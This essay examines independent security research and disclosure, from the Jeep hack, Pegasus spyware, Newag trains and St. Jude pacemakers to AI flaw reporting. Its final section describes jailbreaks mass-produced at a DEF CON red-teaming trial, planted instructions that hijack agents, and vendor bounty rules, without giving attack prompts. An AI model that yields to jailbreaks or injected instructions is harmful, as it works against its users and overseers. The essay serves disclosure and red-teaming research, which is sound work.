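Charlie Miller, one of the three researchers behind "No More Free Bugs", bought a Jeep Cherokee and studied it with fellow security researcher Chris Valasek. They found they could reach the car's entertainment system over a mobile phone network and use it to send commands to the brakes, steering and engine. They had no permission from the maker, Fiat Chrysler, but they shared their findings with it for about nine months before publication.

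On 16 July 2015 Fiat Chrysler released a software update. Owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer, and the company's notice gave little indication of how serious the problem was. Five days later *Wired* published a story in which its reporter Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep on a motorway in St. Louis while Miller and Valasek cut its power from a house miles away. Sprint, the mobile network operator, soon blocked the connection they had used. On 24 July Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

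Fiat Chrysler released a patch as an optional update after the private report. The published story led it to issue a recall within three days, though publicity may not have been the only reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, was already investigating how the company had handled earlier ones, and two days after the Jeep recall the company accepted penalties of up to $105 million in that case. The regulator welcomed the Jeep recall and opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked.

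Fiat Chrysler had known about part of the problem for 18 months without recalling a car. It told the regulator in a filing that another company's security test had identified the open connection in January 2014, well before Miller and Valasek's report. Fiat Chrysler maintained that it had found no defect and was acting out of caution.

Critics objected that the demonstration had endangered other drivers. The complaint was fair. The reporter lost power in live traffic, among drivers who hadn't agreed to take part, and a test on a closed track would have proved the same point, though it might have attracted less attention. The researchers later published a detailed technical paper, which let other specialists check the work, but withheld some of the code an attacker would need.

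### NSO Group's spyware

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that can take over a phone and read its messages. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has studied Pegasus mainly through its targets. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with links that promised secrets about torture. He forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab without opening the links. He was entitled to share them, and nobody had to break into NSO's systems.

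Citizen Lab, working with the security company Lookout, found that the links led to an attack using three previously unknown flaws in Apple's software. Apple confirmed the flaws and released a patch about ten days after hearing of them. The patch was strong independent evidence that the attack was real. Citizen Lab had to rely more on inference to link the attack to NSO, using internet addresses and traces in the code. NSO said it sold only to authorised governments to fight crime and terrorism, and has repeatedly disputed Citizen Lab's findings.

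The patch protected iPhone users, but it didn't change NSO's business. In September 2021 Citizen Lab reported another Pegasus attack on a Saudi activist's phone, and Apple had to patch its software again. NSO lost a valuable tool with each discovery, but it could replace it.

Journalists and companies with more resources later pursued NSO over its Pegasus spyware. In 2019 WhatsApp detected an attack on about 1,400 of its users and sued NSO. Citizen Lab helped WhatsApp identify more than 100 journalists, activists and other members of civil society among those targeted. In July 2021 a group of news organisations, working with Amnesty International, published an investigation based on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers. Amnesty published its methods for finding traces of Pegasus, and Citizen Lab reviewed them independently. NSO denied that the list was a record of its customers' targets.

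That November the US Commerce Department put NSO on a list of companies to which American firms can't export technology without a licence, saying that it had supplied spyware that governments used against journalists and activists. In December 2024 a federal judge in California found NSO liable for hacking WhatsApp's users, and in May 2025 a jury awarded about $168 million in damages. That October the judge cut the punitive part of the award to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

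Citizen Lab's evidence helped make these steps possible, but it was not the only cause. WhatsApp discovered the 2019 attack through its own monitoring and had the money to sue for years. The sanctions and the order restricted NSO but did not end its trade, since its customers are governments, which may care more about whether a tool works than about the seller's reputation.

### Newag's trains

The Polish manufacturer Newag sold its Impuls trains to regional railways. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, serviced several for the Lower Silesian railway, and the trains then would not start, although their computers reported no fault. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking team, who examined the trains with the workshop's permission but not Newag's. They got the first trains running that August, shortly before the railway was due to take the work away from SPS.

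The three extracted and analysed the control software and said that it contained conditions for disabling a train. Some versions did so if the train stood still for many days, as it would during a long repair, and others if it was at a competitor's workshop. They compared software from trains with several operators and described their findings in the press and at a hacker conference in December 2023. Other specialists could follow the reasoning, but they would need access to the trains or their code to confirm it fully.

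Newag denied putting any such locks in its software. It blamed a smear campaign by competitors, suggested that someone else had tampered with the code, and said that the hackers' changes could make the trains unsafe. Safety is a reasonable concern with any modified train, though Dragon Sector said it had restarted the trains without altering the code. Outside tampering is a less convincing explanation, because similar conditions were present in trains belonging to different operators.

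Nobody has made Newag admit anything. Polish prosecutors investigated and members of parliament held hearings, but the passengers of Lower Silesia got their trains back because the outsiders worked out how to unlock them. Newag sued SPS and the three researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the case was still before a Warsaw court at the end of 2024. The railways had already bought the trains and depended on them, so they couldn't easily punish Newag by switching to another manufacturer.

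### St. Jude Medical and the short sale

In 2016 MedSec, a small security company, examined pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, along with the bedside transmitters that send data from the implants to doctors. It concluded that an attacker could drain an implant's battery or make the implant malfunction. MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, without telling the manufacturer. Muddy Waters specialises in short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. MedSec would receive a fee and a share of any profit.

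Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016 without technical details of the attacks, and St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% that day. St. Jude called the claims false and misleading and sued Muddy Waters and MedSec in September. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that one supposed sign of a successful attack could also appear when a device wasn't properly connected. Muddy Waters then hired another security firm, Bishop Fox, which reported that it had reproduced important parts of MedSec's work. Readers had to weigh the claims of experts paid by Muddy Waters against the denials of a manufacturer with a $25 billion takeover at stake.

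In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) largely settled the matter by confirming that the transmitters had vulnerabilities that could let someone drain a battery or deliver inappropriate shocks. St. Jude, which Abbott had just bought, released a patch the same day. In August the FDA approved an update for about 465,000 pacemakers implanted in US patients, who had to visit a clinic to receive it. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attacker.

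The trade let MedSec profit without accepting a vendor's confidentiality terms. MedSec defended the trade by saying that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have buried a private report. The FDA gave this some support when it told Abbott, in an April 2017 warning letter, that St. Jude had failed to take proper account of an outside security assessment from 2014.

The objections to MedSec's approach are still serious. A short seller earns money when investors are frightened, whether or not the flaw is ever repaired, and so has a reason to exaggerate. The alarm also reached patients, who couldn't remove their pacemakers while experts argued, and some might have switched off a transmitter that could have warned their doctor of a heart problem. Withholding the details protected patients from copycat attacks but also made the claims hard to check. MedSec could have reported the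 flaws to St. Jude privately and set a deadline, as Miller and Valasek effectively did with the Jeep. But advance notice would have given St. Jude time to prepare a patch and a reply, which would probably have made the trade less valuable.

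## When outside research constrains powerful organisations

The broadest evidence that outsiders can constrain companies comes from the FTC's enforcement record. In *The FTC and Independent Reverse Engineering*, Michael Specter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, and Andy Sellars, a technology lawyer, examined the privacy and security cases that the agency filed between January 2017 and mid-July 2024, and tried to establish how it had learned of each problem. They found 102 public cases containing more than 300 counts, or separate charges.

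They called research independent if a private party did it without being asked by the vendor or the government, and apparently meant to share the results with a regulator or the public. They included a count if the FTC credited such research or if the research was its most likely source. One sign of a likely source was prominent news coverage of the finding before any apparent FTC investigation. They excluded looser links, such as general reporting on an industry that led the agency to investigate for itself.

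Of the 283 counts that required some outside investigation, 26.5% (about 75) qualified, which is about 23% of all the counts. In 33.7% of the cases, at least one count qualified. The programme of ShmooCon (2025), the hacker conference where the work was presented, gives the share as "between a quarter and a third of all FTC actions". The quarter refers to counts and the third to cases.

| What the FTC alleged | Counts needing investigation | Based on independent research |
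|---|---|---|
| Hiding how a company collected, used or disclosed data | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Harmful collection, use or disclosure of data | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| False claims about security | 37 | 16 (43%) |
| False claims about privacy | 42 | 17 (40%) |
| Breaking children's privacy law | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Harmfully poor security practices | 16 | 5 (31%) |

Outsiders contributed most where a company had hidden what it did with data, which they can often discover by watching what an app sends. They contributed least to charges about poor security practices, which are harder to see from outside. The coding rules may exaggerate this difference, because they classify independent research as an unlikely source when only an internal investigation could reveal the problem.

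Vulnerability researchers in the usual sense did only part of this work. Journalists account for 53 of the 106 credits that Specter and Sellars give to finders, unaffiliated researchers for 19, advocacy groups for 12, security companies for 10 and academics for 7. Credits outnumber qualifying counts, perhaps because some counts had several finders. Jonathan Leitschuh, who found the Zoom flaw, was one of the unaffiliated researchers.

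The figures are approximate. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so the agency may already have been looking into some companies when the news stories appeared. It may also have acted on untraceable private tips from researchers. Specter has petitioned for legal protection for security research, so he has an interest in the result, though he and Sellars published their reasoning for every count and asked others to look for mistakes. The study also starts from cases that the FTC chose to bring, so it can't show whether the 75 counts came from 100 findings or 10,000, or how often research leads to action.

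### A quality that buyers can't judge

The FTC is a small agency, but its consumer protection work is increasingly the starting point for governing digital products in the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*. It can't examine every product itself, so outside security research is useful to it.

Sellars and Specter argue in *Software Screws Around, Reverse Engineering Finds Out* that software security is a credence good, one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after they have bought it. A business owner whose door controller has never failed can't tell whether it is secure or whether no burglar has tried it. Software is too complex for most buyers to examine, and trade secrecy law helps vendors hide how it works.

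Suppose a secure controller costs $15 more to make than an insecure one, and buyers would pay $20 more for it if they could tell the difference. They can't, so if half the controllers on sale are secure, a sensible buyer will pay at most $10 extra for any of them. Careful makers then spend $15 to earn the same extra $10 that careless makers get without spending anything on security. Careful makers cut their spending or leave the market, buyers learn to expect insecure products, and the extra they will pay falls to zero. Economists call this a "lemons market", after the slang for a bad used car. Ross Anderson says in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that security has been a lemons market for generations.

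Certificates are supposed to solve this problem, but vendors usually choose and pay their evaluators, which gives evaluators competing for their business a reason to be lenient. Anderson cites a study of Trust-e, a voluntary seal for websites, that found sites with the seal were more likely than others to try to install malicious software. Well-known brands didn't need the seal, so it mostly attracted sites that did. Anderson calls a review by people who want the product to pass "essentially useless" compared with one by people who are trying to break it.

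The value of outside research doesn't ensure that enough of it gets done. The researcher pays for the work and takes the legal risk, while every buyer benefits. Economists expect people to produce too little of a public good like this, and Specter's *Security Research for the Public Good* treats security research as one.

### Six conditions

Outside research is most likely to change an organisation's behaviour when outsiders can examine the technology directly, others can repeat the demonstration, somebody is clearly responsible, a remedy exists, an audience can punish inaction, and the finder is protected from retaliation. These six conditions come from well-known past cases, so Sony BMG and Volkswagen fit them, as expected. Cases where one condition was missing are more informative.

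Online services give outside researchers much less to examine than a Sony BMG disc that anyone could buy or a Volkswagen that anyone could drive. In 2020 Specter and J. Alex Halderman studied OmniBallot, a US online voting system, by taking apart only the software that ran on voters' devices. They showed that malicious software on a voter's device, or an insider at the company, could change votes. They also found that the company received voters' identities and choices, even from those who planned to print and post their ballots. But they couldn't tell how well the company protected its servers.

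A company can also take access away, as Facebook did to the Ad Observatory, a project at New York University. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they saw each one. The researchers used these copies to find political ads missing from Facebook's public archive. Facebook told them to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its tools for studying ads and posts.

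Facebook said that the extension broke its terms and put users' privacy at risk, and cited its privacy settlement with the FTC. Copying data from a social network can threaten privacy, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect information about users' friends. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The letter carried no penalty, and Facebook did not restore the accounts, though the extension still worked in volunteers' browsers.

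A repeatable demonstration can settle a technical argument years before anybody acts on it. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT for anyone with administrator access. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw, as Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs*, but any customer could run the tool and see the result. Bill Gates did not declare security the company's highest priority until 2002, after years of such demonstrations and a run of damaging worms. Without a repeatable demonstration, the technical argument itself takes longer to settle. When MedSec withheld the details of its attacks on St. Jude's heart devices, patients waited more than four months for the FDA to say who was right.

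Responsibility is often harder to assign than it was for Sony BMG, whose name was on the disc. Anderson describes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to hospital patients and which he says are involved in thousands of deaths a year in the United States. Many of the accidents happen because the pumps are confusing to use, and two pumps sold as the same model can have different buttons for raising the dose. Hospitals are more likely to blame the nurse than the director who bought pumps from half a dozen suppliers. Doubt about responsibility can also be useful to a company, as when Newag suggested that somebody else had tampered with its trains.

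**Remedy.** Fiat Chrysler could recall the Jeep, but Apple can't rewrite the read-only code behind the usbliter8 exploit. Publicity could therefore warn owners of older iPhones but couldn't get the phones repaired. Customers can sometimes act without the vendor, as Delaware and New Jersey did when they stopped using OmniBallot in response to the study of it.

The effect of outside research depends partly on who receives it and what they can do about it. Other places kept using OmniBallot after the study. The officials all had the same evidence, so the difference lay with them, and perhaps with how badly they needed remote voting during the pandemic. Regulators could block Volkswagen's new models, whereas Newag's customers already owned its trains.

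The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used software to collect posts from X, formerly Twitter, and published reports on hate speech there. X sued it in July 2023. According to YubaNet, X blamed the reports for "tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising. Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor* reports that X accused the group of breaking its terms of service and running a "scare campaign". EFF, a digital rights group that supported the center in court, argued that X had presented a weak defamation claim as a breach of contract claim, which can be brought even when a report is true.

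A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that it was "about punishing the Defendants" for their speech (Roth, *Elon Musk X CCDH lawsuit dismissed*). The center won with the help of California's "anti-SLAPP" law, which lets courts quickly throw out lawsuits meant to silence public criticism. But X appealed, and the appeal court didn't hear arguments until 30 September 2026, more than three years after the suit began. A less wealthy group might have given up well before then. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed doubtful of X's claims.

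The anti-SLAPP protection has since weakened. In October 2025, the same appeal court ruled that defendants in federal cases who lose an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*). A researcher with a good defence may therefore have to pay for the rest of the lawsuit before a higher court considers that defence. Park and Thomas's interviews suggest that many researchers would drop the work instead.

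Of these conditions, an audience with power over the organisation seems to make up best for weakness in the others, though a handful of famous cases can only suggest this. MedSec had withheld its evidence and St. Jude sued it, but a patch followed once the FDA backed the finding. Dragon Sector had access to Newag's trains, yet Newag has admitted nothing.

### The case for scepticism

Outsiders examine whatever interests them or advertises their skill. Molnar (2025), in *Securing Public Interest Cybersecurity Researchers in Canadian Universities*, argues that commercial security firms write mostly about threats to governments and large companies, because they want those clients, and that they favour spectacular attacks over the everyday ones that activists and journalists face. Regulators can have the same bias. After hackers showed that they could change the dose on one infusion pump over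 a wireless network, the FDA told hospitals to stop using it, although no patient had died that way. Anderson notes that the FDA gave no such warning about more than 300 models with the ordinary safety problems that were killing people.

Researchers have some reason to choose famous targets, since a flaw in a popular product affects more people. Outsiders also find problems at obscure companies. The FTC cases include one against BLU Products, whose phones were sending data overseas, and one against the advertising company OpenX. Specter proposes that researchers choose projects based on whether the result would change vendors' incentives. That would help, but some products would still go unexamined.

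A more serious objection is that security researchers look for defects, while much of the harm comes from products that work as intended. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* describes a 2019 talk in which Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said that most people who suffer because of technology suffer from "abuse", meaning the technically correct use of a product to cause harm. Goerzen and Coleman add that companies often make their products easy to abuse because they are trying to maximise profit. A company that pays bounties for security flaws won't pay anyone to report that its business model is harmful.

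Other kinds of outsider have exposed such problems. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting tools to exclude certain groups from housing ads. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and her colleagues analysed DNA software used in criminal trials and found that it tended to produce false matches. Most of the FTC counts that Specter and Sellars traced to outsiders also concerned what companies did with data or said about it, rather than programming errors. But the FTC can act only if a company has broken the law. When a practice is harmful, lawful and openly disclosed, outsiders have to persuade customers, advertisers or legislators. X's complaint about its lost advertising suggests that persuading advertisers can work, though X had an interest in exaggerating the loss.

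Some of the industry's fiercest critics now work for it. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman used dozens of interviews and archival records to trace how the hackers of the 1990s turned themselves into respectable experts whom companies and governments would employ. Microsoft hired several of its former opponents, and one member of L0pht summed up Microsoft's policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Goerzen and Coleman think many of these people lost their "oppositional edge" when they joined the industry.

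The hiring resulted from outside pressure. An employee can get a flaw fixed before the product is sold, which no outsider can do, but can't easily publish when the employer refuses to act. Nobody has counted the findings that stayed private for this reason. Chris Wysopal, formerly of L0pht, said at Microsoft's BlueHat conference that many of his colleagues now work for software makers but many others remain independent, according to The CyberWire's *The BlueHat Podcast* (2024).

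The best-funded finders, such as Google's Project Zero, belong to some of the most powerful companies in the industry. They have still been effective. Anderson reports that vendors fixed more than 97% of the flaws Project Zero found, and the team publishes Google's missed deadlines too. But the team looks for flaws in code. It doesn't examine how Google's advertising business uses personal data, and a company has little reason to fund a team that would. Journalists and advocacy groups do most of that work, with far less money. In the FTC data, software companies outside the security industry account for only 3 of the 106 credits.

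Even successful research may leave a product almost as easy to attack as before. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours in a year finds about ten. A defender who tests for 100 million hours, 10,000 times as long, finds about 100,000, or a tenth of the total. On average, the defender will have found only one of the attacker's ten flaws.

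The calculation assumes that flaws are independent, and Anderson says real ones aren't. If 90% of a program's flaws are of one type, a single change to how the vendor builds its software may stop them all. Ozment's work on rediscovery also suggests attackers and defenders tend to look in the same places. Still, the example is a good reason to judge outside research by whether it changes how a vendor works rather than by how many flaws it finds. Microsoft's change of priorities in 2002 probably did more for its customers than any one of the hackers' reports.

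The hardest objection to answer is that the known successes are a selected sample. The FTC study avoids part of this problem by including obscure cases as well as famous ones, but it still begins with companies that a regulator pursued. Although its result was modest, the OmniBallot study is useful here because some governments acted on its finding and others did not.

Many findings never reach anyone who could act on them. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 65% of the hackers surveyed said they had not reported a flaw because there was no clear way to do so. Nearly two-thirds told HackerOne something similar in *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), and 38% blamed "threatening legal language". Both companies sell reporting channels, so they benefit from evidence that hackers need them. A hacker who once withheld a flaw may also have reported hundreds of others, so these figures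 don't show what share of flaws goes unreported.

A study of how often outside research works would have to start with the findings. It could take every report a coordinator received in one year, including those never made public, and check several years later whether each organisation had fixed the flaw, what prompted the fix, and whether the organisation had changed anything else.

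## Reporting flaws in AI systems

An AI company runs websites, databases and payment systems, and a flaw in one of them is an ordinary software vulnerability. If a fault in a chatbot's server lets one customer read another's conversations, the person who finds it can demonstrate it, an engineer can correct the code, and both can check that the attack no longer works. OpenAI rewarded 409 security reports between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company has since more than quadrupled its typical payments for all but minor flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

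Disclosure is harder when the flaw lies in how a model behaves. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so researchers usually cannot point to a faulty line of code. A model can give a good answer to the same question ten times and a dangerous one the eleventh. The developer can retrain the model, filter its answers or change its standing instructions, but these steps often make a failure rarer without ruling it out. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that a company can change a hosted model without users noticing, which prevents outsiders from repeating the original test.

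Rival models can also share a flaw, so a finder who tells only one developer may leave users of the others exposed. The same problem arises when many products contain the same software, but that software has a name and a maintainer who can fix it for everyone.

People also expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly useless but a report of a method that reliably gets spam past the filter is valuable. Some kinds of behaviour, however, are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

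Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Developers would state the intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and known limits. This definition has the same weakness as Leverett's counter-proofs, since few behaviours count as flaws if the developer promises little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by adding to the card any use that becomes common, even if the developer never planned for it.

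### Three failures in 200 attempts

In another invented example, a company says that its health chatbot will tell anyone with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance. Ruth Beale describes such symptoms in 200 conversations, and in three of them the chatbot tells her to lie down and rest. This failure violates the company's safety policy and could kill someone, even though nobody could use it to break into anything.

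The failure rate in her test is 1.5%. With only three failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If 100,000 people a year describe these symptoms to the chatbot, about 300 to 4,300 of them would get the wrong advice.

Three alarming transcripts couldn't establish this, because they would look the same if Beale had needed 200,000 attempts to get them, a rate of 0.0015%. Her report therefore has to include the attempts that produced nothing alarming as well as those that did.

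| What Beale reports | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| The product, model version and date, and whether she used the website, an app or the programmers' interface | The model may behave differently in each, or may have changed since |
| All 200 questions and answers | To calculate the rate and rule out selective evidence |
| How she chose the questions and what she counted as a failure | 200 versions of one odd sentence reveal little about ordinary users |
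| The policy that the answers violate | To separate a flaw from a limit the company has already admitted |
| Who could come to harm, and how badly | To decide how urgent it is |
| Whether she has published the finding or plans to | To prepare before other people learn of it |

Suppose the developer retrains the model, asks the 200 questions again and gets no failures. If the failure rate were still 1.5%, the probability of this would be 0.985^200, or about 5%. But the original rate may have been as low as 0.3%, in which case an unchanged model would pass more than half the time. As a rule of thumb, after *n* attempts without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 0.3% would therefore take about 1,000 attempts without a failure, and 0.1% would take about 3,000.

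The new attempts should also use new wording, because the developer may have trained the model on Beale's questions. They should include cases where the person doesn't need an ambulance, since a chatbot that sent everyone with indigestion to hospital would pass her test. Cattell and colleagues would keep the examples from each accepted report and run them again on later versions, because a flaw that disappears can return.

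Some developers require failures to be much more frequent. One category of the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers text that hijacks an agent, an AI system that acts for its user, for example by browsing or sending email. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. One that worked 1.5% of the time wouldn't qualify, although an attacker who reached 10,000 users with it could expect to hijack 150 of their agents. But the threshold makes reports easy to check, because an engineer who tries a valid attack ten times will almost always see it work at least once.

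### A trial at DEF CON

If a software vendor rejects a valid report, the finder can publish it and let others test it themselves. Cattell and colleagues think this works less well for AI, because only the developer may have the data to show whether a finder's examples are typical. They propose an independent panel to settle disputes, which could examine the developer's confidential data if necessary.

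In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, tested part of this scheme on its model OLMo at the DEF CON hacker conference. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days, submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 in total. The software recorded every question and answer, so nobody could hide the attempts in which the model behaved well.

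The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they showed one example of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure. To keep people interested, they began paying $50 for a striking single example and $500 for evidence of a general problem. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and collected $50 for each. The judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day. The change frustrated one security engineer, who still went on to document more general failures and left with $2,350.

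Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. Its model card could be read as supporting that use, so the institute changed the card to exclude it. A developer that can resolve a flaw this way has an easier option than repairing it, but the new card warns only the people who read it. The model could still give the same advice to everyone else.

The judges found that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in an unusually permissive way, which made the jailbreaks easier. Commercial chatbots also combine a model with filters and other parts that outsiders can't see, so someone who reports a flaw often can't tell which part failed.

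The trial is good evidence that ordinary hackers can learn to write statistical reports if they get a lot of help. It is weaker evidence for the independent panel, because the judges came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, its partner in OLMo's safety programme. The judges could also consult specialists, including experts on the legal system, and a company that receives reports from the general public would need many more specialists.

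### Permission to test

Beale probably wouldn't get into trouble for her questions about chest pain, but someone testing whether a chatbot helps with crimes might. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others banned attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The bans are aimed at criminals, but they also cover people checking whether the safeguards work.

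A company can enforce its terms without a lawsuit by closing a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, after he documented what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because they could download and test them on their own computers.

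The paper and a March 2024 open letter asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue good-faith researchers under hacking or copyright law, and would waive the terms that forbid their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would restore any it closed by mistake. In return, researchers would protect other people's privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period such as 90 days.

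The hard part is telling researchers from attackers, who may type the same things. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, give them access through traceable accounts and take responsibility for misuse. Alternatively, a company could review suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process. Either way, the company wouldn't be the only judge of good faith. A company can't waive criminal law, so researchers who test for illegal images would still need the government to give them legal protection.

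The evidence for a chilling effect comes mostly from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such research. But the proposal had some effect before publication, when OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the boundaries remained unclear.

Many of the same people wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which also proposed standard flaw reports and a way to pass them to every affected company. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) illustrates how that might work. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) again argues for both safe harbours and points out that developers could offer most of this protection by contract, without waiting for legislation.

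Researchers gained some protection in 2024, when the US Copyright Office explained that common AI testing techniques don't violate the ban on breaking software locks, although it refused to exempt AI research from the ban. Other techniques may still violate it, according to *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024). The Office's statement doesn't cover terms of service, so a developer can still close a researcher's account.

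HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that companies adopting it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and support them if somebody else sues. The safe harbour applies only to systems that the company owns or controls, so a bank that builds its chatbot on another company's model may be unable to authorise testing of the model itself.

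Anthropic revised its security bounty policy in May 2026 but still reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. It generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its rules, and promises not to sue those who do. But it excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers from the programme, and asks people to email those reports to a separate address. It isn't clear whether the promise not to sue covers the testing behind those reports.

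### One form for many recipients

A researcher with permission to test still has to find out where to send the result. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases of AI failures. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The team found five problems and built a free, open-source form to address them.

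| Problem | What the team found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a channel | Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed; only 3 of the 12 accepted anonymous reports | Lists 15 channels and when to use each; requires no identity to create a report |
| Knowing what counts | Some accepted only security flaws, others only harm that had already happened | Accepts every kind of flaw or incident |
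| Giving enough detail | Forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most didn't ask which version or product was involved | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30 |
| Reaching everyone affected | 8 of the 12 coordinated with other organisations, but there was little sign of developers sharing reports with rivals | Sends one report to several recipients |
| Handling illegal material | Few warned that sending evidence of child sexual abuse can itself be a crime | Stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities |

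The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Beale would answer no to all three, so the form would classify her finding as a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. It would then skip the questions about attackers and move to those about the affected product, the possible harm and how to reproduce the failure.

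At the end, Beale could download the report and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. The form suggests recipients based on her answers, such as the developer of a model she names. It sends the report by email or directly into the recipient's system, in a machine-readable format. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, so there is no central store of unrepaired flaws for an attacker to steal.

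The consultations showed that people who find flaws want a short form, while people who repair them want every detail. No form can fully satisfy both. The six required fields favour finders, so developers may have to ask them for the remaining details.

The evidence so far on how FLARE-AI works in practice comes from trial sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. The researchers pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, and the team corrected both. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports, but Longpre and colleagues do not say how many reports have been sent or how many flaws have been fixed, and they leave it to later research to test whether the form increases either number.

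FLARE-AI should save finders work, but it puts little pressure on developers, who can still ignore a well-organised report. Sending a flaw to several companies also increases the chance of a leak, and one company's fix may reveal the flaw before its rivals have dealt with it. CERT/CC, whose staff helped write the paper, is familiar with these problems and usually handles them by agreeing a publication date, but a date is harder to set when nobody knows whether the flaw can be completely fixed.

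### What developers will pay for

Many companies that sell AI products still don't ask for reports of AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the published policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025 and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The vendors that mentioned AI flaws were much more willing to accept reports of threats to data and property than complaints about what a model produced.

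| Subject of the report | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Planted instructions that take over the model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements presented as fact | 1 | 6 |

The counts come from written policies, and a company may still read a report it won't pay for. But Piao and colleagues also found that most publicly recorded AI incidents concern harmful content, the area the policies cover least consistently. Beale's finding about chest pain would fall into a category that vendors exclude more often than they accept.

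To explain their exclusions, eight vendors said that some reports showed no real effect on security, seven that the behaviour was expected, five that it couldn't be reproduced reliably, and two that they couldn't patch it. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. It accepts reports of abuse through a separate channel. The argument about sessions is reasonable when a chatbot tells a rude joke, but not when it helps its user make a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

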